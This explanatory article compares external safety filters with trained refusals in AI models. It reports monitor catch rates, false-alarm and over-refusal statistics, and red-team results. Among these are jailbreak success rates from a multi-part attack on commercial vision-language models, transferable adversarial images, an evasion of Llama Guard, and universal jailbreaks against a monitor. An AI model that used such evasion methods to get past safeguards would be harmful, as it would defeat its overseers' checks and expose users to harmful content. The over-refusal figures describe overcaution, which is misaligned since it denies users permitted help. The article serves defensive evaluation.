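OpenAI measured its two-stage monitor on difficult cases in biology and cybersecurity, but gives no separate figures for images. The first three result columns below show the share of high-risk cases that the monitor caught. The last column shows what the overall rate would be if the prompt check and the answer check missed cases independently.

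| Area | Prompt check | Answer check | Overall | Overall if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

If "overall" means that at least one check caught the case, the two checks tend to miss the same cases. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check raised the catch rate by less than one point. The same problem can arise between a trained model and a filter. The chance that harmful content gets through both is

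P(harm reaches user) = P(model answers) · P(filter misses | model answers)

The second factor is the filter's miss rate on requests that got past the model. This may be much higher than the filter's average miss rate, because a request that gets past one may also get past the other. The company says it trains GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce the overlap in their errors.

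It is hard to tell from published accuracy figures what share of harmful content the filters catch. OpenAI gives its moderation model a score between 0 and 1 for each category, which combines the share of harmful texts it flags with the share of its flags that are correct, across all possible thresholds. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.875 on violence and 0.747 on illicit instructions. All these scores are for text, even in categories where the model also accepts images.

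In October 2025, OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, a safety classifier that reasons about a written policy, had an accuracy of 46.3% in tests on text rather than images. This figure understates its accuracy on individual policies, because a result counted as correct only if the classifier labeled the text correctly under several policies at once. With five policies, a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent.

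The reports contain less information about false alarms. The results for the GPT-5.6 monitor include the share of harmful cases caught but not the share of harmless ones blocked. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It also says they can inconvenience ordinary users, who can retry on a less capable model. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had adjusted Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards to cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, although they still intervened more often than Opus 5's.

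Trained refusals also produce false alarms. In the GPT-5.6 report, GPT-5.4 over-refused 30.4% of harmless biology requests, GPT-5.5 8.3% and Sol 1.1%. Over the same three models, the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 96.1% to 95.8% and then 94.3%. The image tests contain only disallowed requests, so whether the same happened with images is unknown.

The company doesn't say how much time the monitor adds. In a two-stage design, the average delay is

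average delay = t_fast + p · t_slow

where p is the share of messages that go on to the slow check. If the fast check takes 20 milliseconds, the slow one takes two seconds and 1% of messages need it, the average is 40 milliseconds. Those figures are invented, but they show why companies avoid running the slow check on everything. A user whose harmless message triggers it still waits the full two seconds.

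### Stacked defenses on commercial VLMs

*Multi-Faceted Attack*, presented at AAAI 2026, tested 17 VLMs, nine of them commercial. The researchers describe the usual commercial defense as a combination of safety training, a system prompt, and filters on input and output. They combined several attacks, each aimed at a different part of that defense, and had five people judge every answer.

The combined attack succeeded on an average of 58.5% of requests, and on about 52% for the commercial models. The rate ranged from 20.0% for GPT-4.1 to 90.0% for Grok-2-Vision. Judging by the percentages, each model probably received about 40 requests, so GPT-4.1 probably gave eight harmful answers. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and their developers may have fixed these particular weaknesses.

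The results suggest, but don't prove, that filters help. An older text jailbreak worked on 37.5% to 85.0% of requests to the open models and never on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers credit content filters for the difference, but they couldn't switch the filters off, and the OpenAI models also had different safety training. The same jailbreak worked 97.5% of the time on Grok-2-Vision, so being a commercial product did not by itself protect a model.

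Some weaknesses were common to several models. The team optimized one image against the vision encoder of MiniGPT-4 and used it on five other open VLMs. Their average attack success rate was 53.5% with the image and 14.5% without any attack. The increase ranged from 7.5 percentage points for Llama 3.2 to 60 for mPLUG-Owl2. The experiment tested only the models, not their filters, but an image-reading filter with a similar encoder could plausibly be fooled in the same way.

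Text filters also shared weaknesses, though less predictably. An evasion developed on two versions of Llama Guard fooled the newer Llama Guard 3 on every request in one test set but on only 5% of those in another. Combining filters from different developers may therefore help, but whoever deploys them would have to test that combination.

### Switching the filters off

Unlike the AAAI team, a company can run the same attack with and without its filters. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. It used the best universal jailbreak (one that works on many requests without changes) that its automated search had found. The attacker completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking turned off and 10.0% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, the attacker completed none.

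The external safeguards clearly stopped the attack here. But Sol also completed 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak, so the test doesn't seem to measure whether trained refusals could have stopped it. The final result of zero applies to an attack that the developers had already studied. In every round of its own testing, the UK AI Security Institute found new universal jailbreaks for cyber requests, often within hours, and it expected to find more. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could read the safety model's reasoning and see the filters' decisions.

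For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra also resisted 99.79% of attacks that used outside content to redirect the model, up from 96.23%, and attributes this to adversarial training with an automated attacker. In a separate test with fixed jailbreaks, half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data, which makes memorization a less likely explanation for Astra's high refusal rates.

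These results are the best signs so far that adversarial training works at the scale of commercial models. However, none is specific to images, and the developer chose both the attacks and the judges.

To compare training with filtering properly, researchers would need to test the original model and the safety-trained model, each with and without the filter. They would attack each of these four versions and also send it harmless requests with images. None of the studies and reports above does all of this. OpenAI varies only the filters in its jailbreak experiment, and changes the whole model in its comparison of Astra with Sol.

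### Where each approach has the advantage

Filters are easier to change than trained refusals. A company can add one for a newly discovered attack without retraining the model or risking its other abilities, and can use the same design for several models. Filters can also compensate when a model gets worse in one area. When GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than its predecessor on disallowed sexual content in May 2026, OpenAI added a safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users.

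Trained refusals are better suited than filters to requests that need a partial answer. A filter mostly allows or blocks, while a model can describe a photograph, decline to identify the person in it and explain why. The model already processes the image and the whole conversation, so it can use both without an extra step. But correcting a mistake requires more training, which can cause over-refusal or damage other skills.

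For a company that keeps its weights private, it makes sense to use both trained refusals and external filters, as long as they fail on different requests. But developers who trust the filters too much may do harm by accepting a weaker model. Anthropic's September 2026 report shows that the two need separate checks. Fable 5.1's external safeguards became less prone to false alarms, while Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

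Once a developer releases a VLM's weights, the trained refusals come with the model, although later fine-tuning can weaken them. A separate filter works only if the person or company running the model chooses to use it. A business that builds a service on the model has good reason to add a filter, but someone who downloads the model to get harmful answers will leave it out.
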